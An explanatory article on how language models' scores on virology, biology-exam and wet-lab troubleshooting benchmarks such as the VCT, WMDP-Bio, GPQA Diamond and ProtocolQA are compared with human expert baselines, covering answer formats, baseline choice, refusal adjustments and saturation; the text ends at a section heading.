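# How language models score against experts on virology and wet-lab troubleshooting tests

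## How a model's score is compared with an expert's

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Since 2023, their developers and several outside groups have tested them with biology questions about university exam material, laboratory protocols that contain a mistake, and failed experiments in virology, the study of viruses. Many of these testers also gave the questions to practising scientists and compared their scores with the models'.

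A language model that can explain why an experiment failed could speed up work on vaccines, but it could also help somebody misuse a virus. OpenAI suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. Four of the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards at release, therefore measure that skill. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that a score of 60% has no clear real-world meaning by itself and that the most useful comparison is usually with the performance of human experts.

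### Wet labs and what goes wrong in them

A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle cells, viruses and chemicals rather than work on computers. Much of the work is finding out why something failed. One example is bacterial transformation, a routine technique that biology students learn early on. The student mixes harmless bacteria with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and warms them briefly so that some of them take it up. The plasmid carries a gene that protects the bacteria against an antibiotic, so only bacteria with the plasmid should grow into colonies on a plate containing that antibiotic. If that plate is empty the next morning, but bacteria from the same tube have grown thickly on a plate without the antibiotic, the student has to work out what went wrong.

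This is a troubleshooting question, which describes a failed experiment and asks for the cause or the remedy. The second plate rules out dead bacteria. Perhaps the bacteria had lost their ability to take up DNA, or the student had used plates with the wrong antibiotic. A reader could learn of both possibilities from a textbook. An experienced researcher would first ask whether somebody had already thawed the tube of bacteria and refrozen it. The supplier's leaflet warns that this ruins the cells' ability to take up DNA, but researchers learn to suspect that a colleague did it anyway after losing a week's work to the same mistake. Practical know-how of this kind, which people gain by doing the work and seldom write down, is called tacit knowledge.

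OpenAI intends its tacit-knowledge questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and its troubleshooting questions to be obscure to anyone who has not tried the protocol. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that multiple-choice tests generally miss "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes with practice. A model might correctly explain why a plate is empty even if its user cannot handle fragile cells without killing them.

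### Answer formats and guessing

An examiner could turn the failed transformation into a single-choice question, where the test taker picks one of, say, four explanations. Blind guessing then earns 1/4 of the marks on average. Someone who knows a fraction *x* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *x* + (1 − *x*)/4 on average, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing about 47% of the answers.

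Multi-select scoring is much harsher, since it gives credit only for choosing every true statement and no false one. The same question might ask which of these could explain the empty plate:

- The bacteria were dead before the student spread them.
- The bacteria had lost their ability to take up DNA.
- The antibiotic in the plate had decayed.
- The plate contained a different antibiotic from the one the plasmid protects against.

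The second and fourth statements are right. A decayed antibiotic is ruled out because everything would have grown. Ticking only the second statement scores zero. Each statement is effectively a true-or-false question, so *k* statements allow 2^*k* patterns of answers, and a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^*k*. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions on practical virology that the nonprofit SecureBio made with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions have four to ten statements each, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from 1/16 to 1/1,024.

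The format also lowers the scores of people who know a lot. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the expert gets full credit on 41% of four-statement questions (0.8^4) and 11% of ten-statement questions (0.8^10). The virologists' average score on the VCT, which was in the twenties, is therefore compatible with a good deal of expertise.

Changing a test's format can change how two models appear to compare. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, using OpenAI's o1 and the newer o3. OpenAI measured 59% for both models on a single-choice version of the VCT, while SecureBio measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3 on the multi-select version. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates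 stronger models from weaker ones. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain all of the difference in results.

The test taker answers an open-ended question in free text, and a grader marks the answer against a rubric. For the transformation, the rubric might require the answer to name one of the two likely causes and propose a check, such as repeating the experiment with a plasmid known to work, and it might give no marks to any answer that blames dead bacteria. Guessing earns almost no marks, but the score depends on the grader, which is often another language model. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders are biased towards models of their own family. They also mention test designers who found multi-select questions harder for models than open-ended ones, because fluent writing can make up for gaps in knowledge.

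### Which expert?

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions. It needs to be a single number, and there are several ways of getting one out of a group of people who did very differently. Here are ten invented experts on an invented test:

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 | 54 |

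A model takes the same test and scores 28%.

| Baseline | How to find it | Value | Model at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Midpoint between the fifth and sixth of the ten | 23% | Above |
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by ten | 26% | Above |
| 80th percentile | Score that eight of the ten do not exceed | 30% | Below |
| Best individual | Highest single score | 54% | Below |
| Consensus | Most common answer to each question, marked as one exam paper | 61% | Below |

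A report could accurately describe this model as either better than the average expert or worse than a good one. A model that scored 25% would be above the median expert but below the mean, because expert J's high score raises the mean.

The consensus score depends on the experts' answers to each question, which their total scores don't show, so the 61% is invented. The consensus can score higher than the best expert because experts make different mistakes. Suppose three experts answer three questions, and each gets a different one wrong. Each scores 67%, but the consensus scores 100% because two of the three answer each question correctly. If most of the experts share a misconception about a question, the consensus answer will be wrong too.

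In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio gives a related explanation for the low individual scores on the VCT. Each question's answer key reflects agreement among a few virologists, and individual virologists were worse at matching it than SecureBio had expected. Combining experts' separate answers is still different from having them discuss a question. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*) to study how experts do on the VCT when they work as a group.

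All these baselines are in use. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile as its threshold on three of its four wet-lab tests and the consensus on the fourth. SecureBio also reports the percentage of experts whom a model outscores, comparing the model with each expert only on the questions that expert answered. This method can include experts who took only part of the exam, but it can also give a lot of weight to an expert who answered very few questions. On one test of rare knowledge, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

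### Conditions for a fair comparison

With only ten experts, the mean score is imprecise. The scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which gives the mean a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 17% to 35%. The model's score of 28% is well inside that interval. Without expert J, the experts' mean would have been 23%, with no change in the model's performance.

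For this reason McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the uncertainty of both the human and model scores, the number of experts, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. The meaning of "expert" varies between tests. One of OpenAI's baselines comes from scientists with a PhD and more than a year in a wet lab, whereas SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities. Specialists answering within their own field should score higher than generalists answering every question.

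Under the standard, reports should also give the time limit, the time experts actually spent, the resources they could use and their incentives to do well. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional study in which fifteen experts have up to eight hours, may search the internet but not consult an AI, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. Bored or hurried experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

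Much of this advice is older than the biology tests. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and programs matching questions, accounting for human fatigue, and reporting how much participants differ from one another. One of its cautionary examples is an image classifier that was claimed to have beaten human performance but had been compared with only one annotator.

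Reports often don't follow this advice. In the related field of models that answer questions about pictures, *HumanVQA* (2026) contains an audit of 101 benchmark reports, of which 49 give a human baseline and only one states a time limit. In biology, Reed and colleagues checked three system cards from spring 2025 against the standard. The one for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three more. They note that this comparison is still flawed because, on the virology test, the human score comes from the multi-select format and the model's from the easier single-choice format.

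### The date of a crossing

An expert crossing is the release date of the first model to score above a stated expert baseline. The date depends on which baseline is used. In the invented example, the median and the consensus are 38 points apart, and models might need years to cover that distance.

The public can have access to a model long before anyone finds out that it outscores experts. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024. SecureBio recognised this about a year later, when it had the finished test and the experts' scores to compare.

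Release dates are therefore the better guide to when a capability became available, and measurement dates to when people could have acted on it. A crossing date can move earlier if someone later tests an overlooked older model. Developers also sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a score obtained today under an old name does not always belong to the original release date. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

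### When the model declines to answer

Developers train their models to refuse some requests that could help with biological weapons, and the models then also refuse some exam questions. If the grader marks a refusal as a wrong answer, the score reflects both the model's ability and its tendency to refuse. Testers try to correct for this with a refusal-adjusted score, which they can produce in three ways.

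On a test of 100 questions, a model might decline 20 and get 48 of the other 80 right. A helpful-only version of the model, which is trained not to refuse, might also get 48 of those 80 right, along with 9 of the 20 that the first model declined.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment: refusals count as wrong | 48/100 | 48% |
| Refusals count as correct | (48 + 20)/100 | 68% |
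| Refusals left out | 48/80 | 60% |
| Helpful-only model takes the whole test | (48 + 9)/100 | 57% |

With an expert baseline of 58%, the first two adjustments put the model above the experts and the third puts it below.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct on its wet-lab tests and calls the result a conservative upper bound. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability, but it credits the model with knowledge it may not have, and more refusals can mean a higher score. On OpenAI's 60 four-option questions, the adjustment alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past a consensus baseline of 80%.

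SecureBio leaves refusals out when it scores its question-and-answer tests, which assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it declined. In the example, the model would have done worse on those questions because they were harder. The assumption matters more as the model refuses more questions. SecureBio found that one model declined over 90% of the questions on one test, which left less than a tenth to score.

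With a helpful-only model, testers don't have to guess how refusals affected the score. SecureBio asks developers for access to such models in its published testing principles, but outsiders can get it only if the developer agrees. The extra training can also lower a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

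## Exams of biology and general science knowledge

The oldest of these tests resemble student exams. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so random guessing would score about 25%. MMLU covers general academic knowledge, WMDP-Bio covers knowledge related to biological weapons, and GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science.

### MMLU and its 90% expert

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics to professional law and include college biology and virology. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each subject has at least 100 questions in the main test set.

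The expert score for MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate, as no group of experts sat the test. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how people had done on the real exams behind the questions and took the score at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the medical licensing questions. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess". The 95th percentile is a much stricter standard than a mean or a median, and the overall score describes a hypothetical person who does better than 95% of candidates in all 57 subjects, including virology and law.

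OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. The first model above the expert level was Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.04% for it, against 87.29% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google got both figures by sampling 32 worked answers to each question. Gemini Ultra's margin over the experts was 0.24 percentage points, or about 34 questions in 14,000. Because that is roughly one standard error and the expert baseline is partly guesswork, December 2023 is only an approximate date for when models passed the experts. The lead was clearer by September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores of 90.8% and 92.3% for the two versions of its o1 model, with a single attempt at each question.

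### The faulty virology questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 93.9% on college biology but only 58.2% on virology. The lower score does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 knew little about viruses.

The explanation was mostly errors in the exam itself. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and the experts found faults in 57 of those on virology. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions. Many of these were easy, such as one asking for the description of a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspected that something had gone wrong when the questions were copied from a virology textbook's question bank.

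If a fraction *w* of the answer keys are wrong, a candidate with perfect knowledge can score at most 1 − *w*, because they lose the mark on each of those questions. Other faults lose them some of the marks, depending on whether they can work out what the examiner meant. The table applies this to the virology questions. In the low case, the candidate guesses blindly on unclear questions and picks at random when there are two right answers. In the high case, the candidate always chooses the keyed answer on both kinds of question.

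| Kind of question | Number in 100 | Marks, low case | Marks, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| More than one right answer | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear question | 14 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Other faults | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 67 |

A virologist who knew everything would score between 50% and 67%. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60%. On the 43 sound questions, the same models scored between 86% and 93%.

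A score above 67% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers. The most likely reason would be contamination, meaning that the model's training data included test questions or their sources. Gema and colleagues found hints of this in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

Removing the faulty questions also changed the models' ranking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place in virology to joint first. The new order means little, though, because only three correct answers separated the best of the ten models from the worst. The count of 57 faults is somewhat uncertain. When three annotators separately judged whether the virology questions were faulty, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 1.0 for formal logic questions.

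Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, with virology by far the worst subject. If a model lost a mark on every faulty question, its maximum score would be about 93.5%. The o1 scores were within three points of that.

These faults also affect the date when models first passed the expert baseline. The 89.8% baseline comes largely from people marked against the real exams' answer keys, whereas the models were marked against MMLU's faulty ones. If a fraction *e* of a test's questions are faulty, a candidate who answers a fraction *a* of the sound questions correctly and matches the key on a fraction *g* of the faulty ones will score *a*(1 − *e*) + *ge*. With *a* at 89.8%, *e* at 6.49% and *g* at one third, which is roughly what the models managed in virology, the expert's score falls to about 86%, below GPT-4's 87.29%. By this estimate, the first model to pass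 the experts might have been GPT-4, which came out nine months before Google's announcement.

MMLU now has little use for comparing leading models. The independent tester Artificial Analysis lists its current tests on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, and they include MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, but not the original. A model's total MMLU score was never a very good guide to its knowledge of biology. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that the science and non-science subjects measure different abilities, and that a model's overall rank follows its non-science score more closely than its science score.

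### WMDP-Bio

Li and colleagues developed WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The test covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000 to develop. It has 1,520 biology questions in their paper and 1,273 in the version that Ho and Berg describe. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

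Because the test is public, its questions had to stay close to hazardous knowledge without revealing any. Two further specialists screened each biology question for sensitive content. Li and colleagues moved 122 questions to a private test. Two small open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the public set is a reasonable proxy for the private one.

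WMDP is also meant to test methods of "unlearning", or removing selected knowledge from a model. In one experiment, unlearning lowered the score of a small model called Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio, close to chance, and from 52.4% to 22.9% on MMLU's virology questions. Its college biology score barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%. WMDP-Bio therefore seems to overlap a good deal with introductory virology and much less with biology in general.

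Li and colleagues published no expert score for WMDP-Bio. The people who wrote and checked the questions can't serve as a baseline, because they agreed with the answer key by design. Ho and Berg plotted human baselines from later work beside the models' scores on several biology tests, and found that models were mostly below the experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by June 2025. This suggests that models passed experts on WMDP-Bio sometime in those roughly two years, but gives no firm date.

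GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP-Bio in Li and colleagues' paper. Grok 4 scored 87% or 88%, depending on the version, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card compares Grok 4 with human experts on two tests of laboratory problems, but gives no human score for WMDP-Bio. Ho and Berg considered the test largely saturated in June 2025, though xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* still has a section on WMDP.

### GPQA Diamond and its several baselines

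David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023. Specialists wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results. People with or working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending over half an hour on average. GPT-4 scored 39%.

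GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. For a question to qualify, the experts who checked it had to answer correctly, and no more than one of three non-experts could. Artificial Analysis, among others, prints the 65% figure beside Diamond scores, although it comes from the wider set. LabIndex, a directory of benchmarks, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond itself. That number flatters the experts, because their correct answers helped decide which questions went in. (Taken literally, the rule would make it 100%, so the selection must have been a little looser.)

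OpenAI got a cleaner baseline by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news article that Human Progress reposted. OpenAI found that o1 was the first model to beat them. The early version, o1-preview, also did so, scoring 73.3% with one attempt per question. OpenAI released o1-preview to the public on 12 September 2024, seven months after a model first passed the median virologist on the VCT.

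Other baselines give other dates. The scores below are for single attempts.

| Baseline | Expert score | First model above it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recruits on Diamond | Just under 70% | o1-preview (73.3%) | September 2024 |
| Experts on the wider set, flawed questions discounted | 74% | o1 (77.3%) | December 2024 |
| Experts who checked the Diamond questions | 81.3% | o3 (84.1%) | April 2025 |

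The o3 score comes from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard on which o3 is the earliest model to score above 81.3%. The middle row depends on who ran the test, because OpenAI measured o1 at 77.3% with maximum thinking time, but Vals AI measured it at 73.2%, slightly below the baseline.

None of this says much about biology. OpenAI also published scores by subject:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
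|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

The subject scores on GPQA Diamond average out to the overall scores only if biology makes up about a tenth of the test, or 19 questions. Each biology question is then worth more than five percentage points, and o1 beat GPT-4o in biology by only one or two questions. Physics was the main reason o1 outscored the experts. A developer who cites GPQA Diamond as evidence of biological skill is relying on a very small sample.

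By 2026 the leading models were close to a perfect score. When Vals AI last updated its ranking, on 1 September, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated. Artificial Analysis has since measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The research group Epoch AI ran the test on Gemini 4 Argon in October, and LLM Reference's *GPQA* lists the score as 96.4%, two questions more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's.

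Diamond's answer key may also have problems. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions (16) may be invalid. A candidate with perfect knowledge who could only guess on those would be expected to score about 94%, and several models have scored higher. The estimate may be too high, some of the flawed questions may still be answerable, or the models may have seen the answers in training. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

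### Why the exams saturate

A question helps to compare two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. As models improve, most questions stop being useful for comparison because every model answers them correctly. The faulty and ambiguous questions remain, and the ranking of the top models comes to depend on them and on luck.

Models quickly reach high scores on exams of recorded knowledge because they train on much the same material that the examiners used. MMLU's questions were free to read online, and WMDP-Bio's were based on published research papers. *MMLU-Pro* found that letting a model reason in writing before answering did little for its MMLU score, and concluded that MMLU mostly tests knowledge. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond but at most about four points higher on MMLU.

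This also explains why GPQA Diamond remained useful for longer. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, scores rose from 39% to 88% on GPQA Diamond but only from about 82% to 88% on WMDP-Bio. Anyone following WMDP-Bio alone would have missed most of the improvement in scientific reasoning during those two years.

Epoch AI argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the classic benchmark format is no longer useful. These benchmarks used text-only tasks with easily graded answers that a human expert could solve within several hours. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features, for example by adding images or accepting answers that are harder to grade.

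### What the exams leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3 could recite the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but answered 3 when given (1 + 1) × 2. Current models don't make that mistake, but the difference between knowing a rule and applying it also matters in a laboratory. An exam can ask why bacteria need a resistance gene to grow on an antibiotic, but a student whose plate is empty has to work out which of a dozen details about the previous day is relevant, without four explanations to choose from.

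Researchers disagree about how far WMDP-Bio goes beyond textbook knowledge. Li and colleagues say its questions cover some kinds of tacit knowledge, including the kind needed to troubleshoot experiments. Ho and Berg looked at the questions and thought many resembled a science quiz. The format supports Ho and Berg's view, because a question with a short, checkable answer in a published paper is unlikely to depend on tacit knowledge.

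Both sides agree that a low score on WMDP-Bio is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the test probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. OpenAI gave a similar caution about its GPQA result, noting that o1 was better than people with PhDs at some problems but not in all respects.

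Recent work on a wider range of biology tests suggests that the harder questions are still informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many of the tasks were no longer informative about current models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which the researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk.

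## Finding the error in a laboratory protocol: LAB-Bench and its successors

A protocol is the written instructions for an experiment, including the quantities, times and temperatures for every step. A test maker can take a sound protocol, introduce an error into one step and ask what went wrong. To answer, the candidate has to work out how the change would affect the experiment. Several groups have built tests of this kind since 2024. OpenAI gives one to its new models, which were still below the company's expert threshold in September 2026, two years after a model first beat people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond.

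### ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, published LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) in 2024. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) call it the first benchmark to test AI systems on practical research tasks in biology. The tasks include finding information in papers, reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences.

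ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, uses published protocols with a step deliberately altered or left out. Each question describes what would happen if someone followed the faulty protocol and asks which step to change or add.

For example, the usual protocol for the bacterial transformation described earlier warms the bacteria to 42 °C for under a minute. An examiner might change 42 °C to 72 °C and report that no colonies grew, even on a plate without antibiotic. The empty plate means the bacteria are dead, and the only step that could have killed them is the warming.

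In a multiple-choice question, the candidate also sees the right answer. Suppose the options are to warm the bacteria to 42 °C, to add more plasmid, to use fresh antibiotic, or to leave the plates for another day. A candidate who overlooked the 72 °C can still rule out the plasmid and the antibiotic, since neither matters on a plate without antibiotic, and then has an even chance of guessing right. The first option may also prompt the candidate to check the temperature. Someone answering in free text has to find the faulty step unaided.

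CloningScenarios is about molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA, typically to put a gene into a plasmid that bacteria then copy. The questions describe situations from real projects and test whether the candidate understands how scientists plan, carry out and interpret such experiments. They are also multiple-choice, and each covers only a narrow aspect of its scenario.

Laurent and colleagues, who include several of LAB-Bench's makers, write that both parts were very difficult for models at first. Models had surpassed human level on CloningScenarios by November 2025, the date of the two reports they cite for this, by Concordia AI and Anthropic. They also repeat that the human scores on this part come with caveats, which makes the comparison less certain.

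ProtocolQA has been harder to pass, at least for models that anyone can download. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes safety tests of a code-writing model and three other open models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All four scored below the human experts on an 82-question, multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA.

### BioLP-bench and harmless changes

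A candidate who has memorised the original protocol could do well on a test of planted errors by looking for differences from it. BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, makes this strategy less useful by including changes that don't affect the outcome. In the transformation protocol, an examiner might raise the temperature to 72 °C and also keep the bacteria on ice for 35 minutes instead of 30. The candidate has to identify which change ruins the experiment.

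The test covers 11 common laboratory techniques, such as copying and sequencing DNA. Candidates answer in free text, and a language model grades the answers. Meta's results are below, with the same models' scores on WMDP-Bio and on Meta's own multiple-choice protocol test.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | Meta's protocol test | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 46.0% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 50.3% | 25.0% |
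| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 51.0% | 12.5% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 43.6% | 17.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored about the same on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b found more than 1.5 times as many errors on BioLP-bench. Their WMDP-Bio scores would not have helped someone choose between them for help in a laboratory.

Meta developed a protocol test with outside specialists, who wrote 60 full-length protocols for low-risk organisms that share properties with dangerous ones. The 400 multiple-choice questions are about the order of a protocol's steps or a missing step. Qwen3-Coder had the highest score on this test and the lowest on BioLP-bench. The reversal is only suggestive, because each score on Meta's test has a margin of error of nearly five points. Every model scored at least 25 points higher on Meta's test than on BioLP-bench. Some of this gap must come from guessing and from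 seeing the options, but the two tests also use different protocols, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

Meta gives expert scores for three of SecureBio's tests but not for BioLP-bench, so it is hard to know whether 25% is a poor score. It might be respectable, given how low experts score on the VCT.

### LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues built LABBench2 as a successor to LAB-Bench because the original had been simplified in several ways to suit the models of 2024. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice answers, which are easy to grade, and supplied DNA sequences and figures that a scientist would have had to look up. LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 in ProtocolQA2, the new version of the troubleshooting section.

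Laurent and colleagues hired people who had PhDs or were working towards them to write the ProtocolQA2 questions. The writers took protocols from public collections or submitted their own, some of which were unpublished. They had to plant an error that would cause an unambiguous failure, then describe a failed experiment that the error would explain. The protocols are longer and more complex than those in the original ProtocolQA, and sometimes the model has to find the error in a PDF of the published version.

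The prompt also asks the model to name only one important error. Laurent and colleagues added this instruction because models tend to suggest several possible changes. A scientist with a failed experiment might welcome such a list, but it makes grading difficult. Suppose a model's first suggestion is right 45% of the time, and one of its first three is right 65% of the time (both figures are invented). The same model would score 65% if graders accepted any list of three that contained the right answer, but 45% if they required a single answer.

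CloningScenarios became CloningQA, in which the model must design a whole cloning experiment, including the pieces of DNA, the enzymes and every step. It writes the design in a simple formal language, and software simulates the experiment to check whether it would produce the intended DNA. This avoids some of the problems with rubrics, because a working design can pass even if the examiner never thought of it. But there are only 14 of these tasks, so each accounts for about seven percentage points of the score.

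Scores fell by 26 to 46 points from LAB-Bench to LABBench2, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to both free-text answers and more realistic material, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show how far the models are from experts, because experts might find the new questions harder too.

Models lose some marks for reasons that have little to do with understanding biology. The DNA sequences in the cloning tasks are often 3,000 letters or longer, and one miscopied letter can spoil a design. Scores rose substantially when models could use tools, such as one for running code. Biologists normally handle such sequences with software, so a score without tools may understate how much a model could help someone who has that software.

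All of these tests, except perhaps the cloning ones, have the weakness that an examiner chose the errors. Real mistakes may be subtler or more mundane. *K-Bench* (2026) describes how BenchBench-Protocol, a test by the laboratory software company Benchling, avoids this by taking its questions from edits that scientists made to published protocols. Its mix of problems therefore reflects what scientists found worth correcting.

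### OpenAI's open-ended version

OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA to require short free-text answers, and it considers this version harder and more realistic. The questions still present common published protocols with what OpenAI calls "egregious errors", describe the result, and ask the candidate to fix the procedure.

To set the expert baseline, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience took the test. Their median score was 42%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In the same card, OpenAI also reports a figure of 54%, which it calls the "consensus expert baseline". In its 2026 system cards, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses 54% as its threshold but describes it as the 80th percentile of the experts.

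The label on the 54% figure matters because a consensus score can be much higher than the 80th percentile. OpenAI reported a consensus score of 80% and an 80th percentile of 63% on its 60-question test of tacit knowledge. If 54% were really the consensus score on ProtocolQA, the 80th percentile could be much lower, and recent models might already have passed it.

The later label, "80th percentile", is probably the right one. The most common answer is easy to find when everyone picks from the same four options, but with free text someone would first have to decide which answers count as the same. OpenAI has also used the 80th-percentile label consistently since at least July 2026. The scores below are compared with both figures.

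| Model | Date of results | Score | Equivalent out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | Below 42% | Below 45 |
| *Median expert* | | *42%* | *45* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 43.5% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | August 2026 | 44.14% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 41.36% | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct | September 2026 | 45.37% | 49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | 44.4% | 48 |
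| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 34.9% | 38 |
| *OpenAI's threshold* | | *54%* | *58* |

In August 2025, o3 scored highest of the models OpenAI compared, but still below the median scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that all models scored below 54% in July 2026, and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports the same for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The three GPT-6 models also scored below 54% in September, and the best of them needed at least nine more correct answers to reach it.

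The most likely exception is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences that is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on ProtocolQA, which doesn't establish whether it reached 54%. On a separate test, in which models had to link changes in real laboratory protocols to their results, it scored 63.2% against GPT-5.5's 55.8%, so the extra training helped with this kind of problem.

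Models have narrowly passed the other baseline, the median scientist's score of 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July 2026, and an earlier model might have passed 42% at some point after August 2025. OpenAI's 2026 cards compare models only with the 54% figure, so a reader of those cards would not notice that a model had passed the median scientist.

Small differences between these scores mean little. With 108 questions, a score near 44% has a standard error of about five points, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads the median scientist by two questions. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which uses ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios to evaluate models trained on biology papers, averages ten runs to measure how much a model's score varies between attempts. Repeated runs can reduce the error from that variation, but not the error from the choice of protocols, since a different set of 108 might have suited the model better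 or worse.

The 54% threshold is also imprecise because it depends on the scores of one or two scientists near the top of a group of 19. If OpenAI had recruited a different 19, the threshold could easily have moved by several points. The models would still have been below it in most cases, but "uncrossed" describes the result only for this group.

### Why this threshold is still standing

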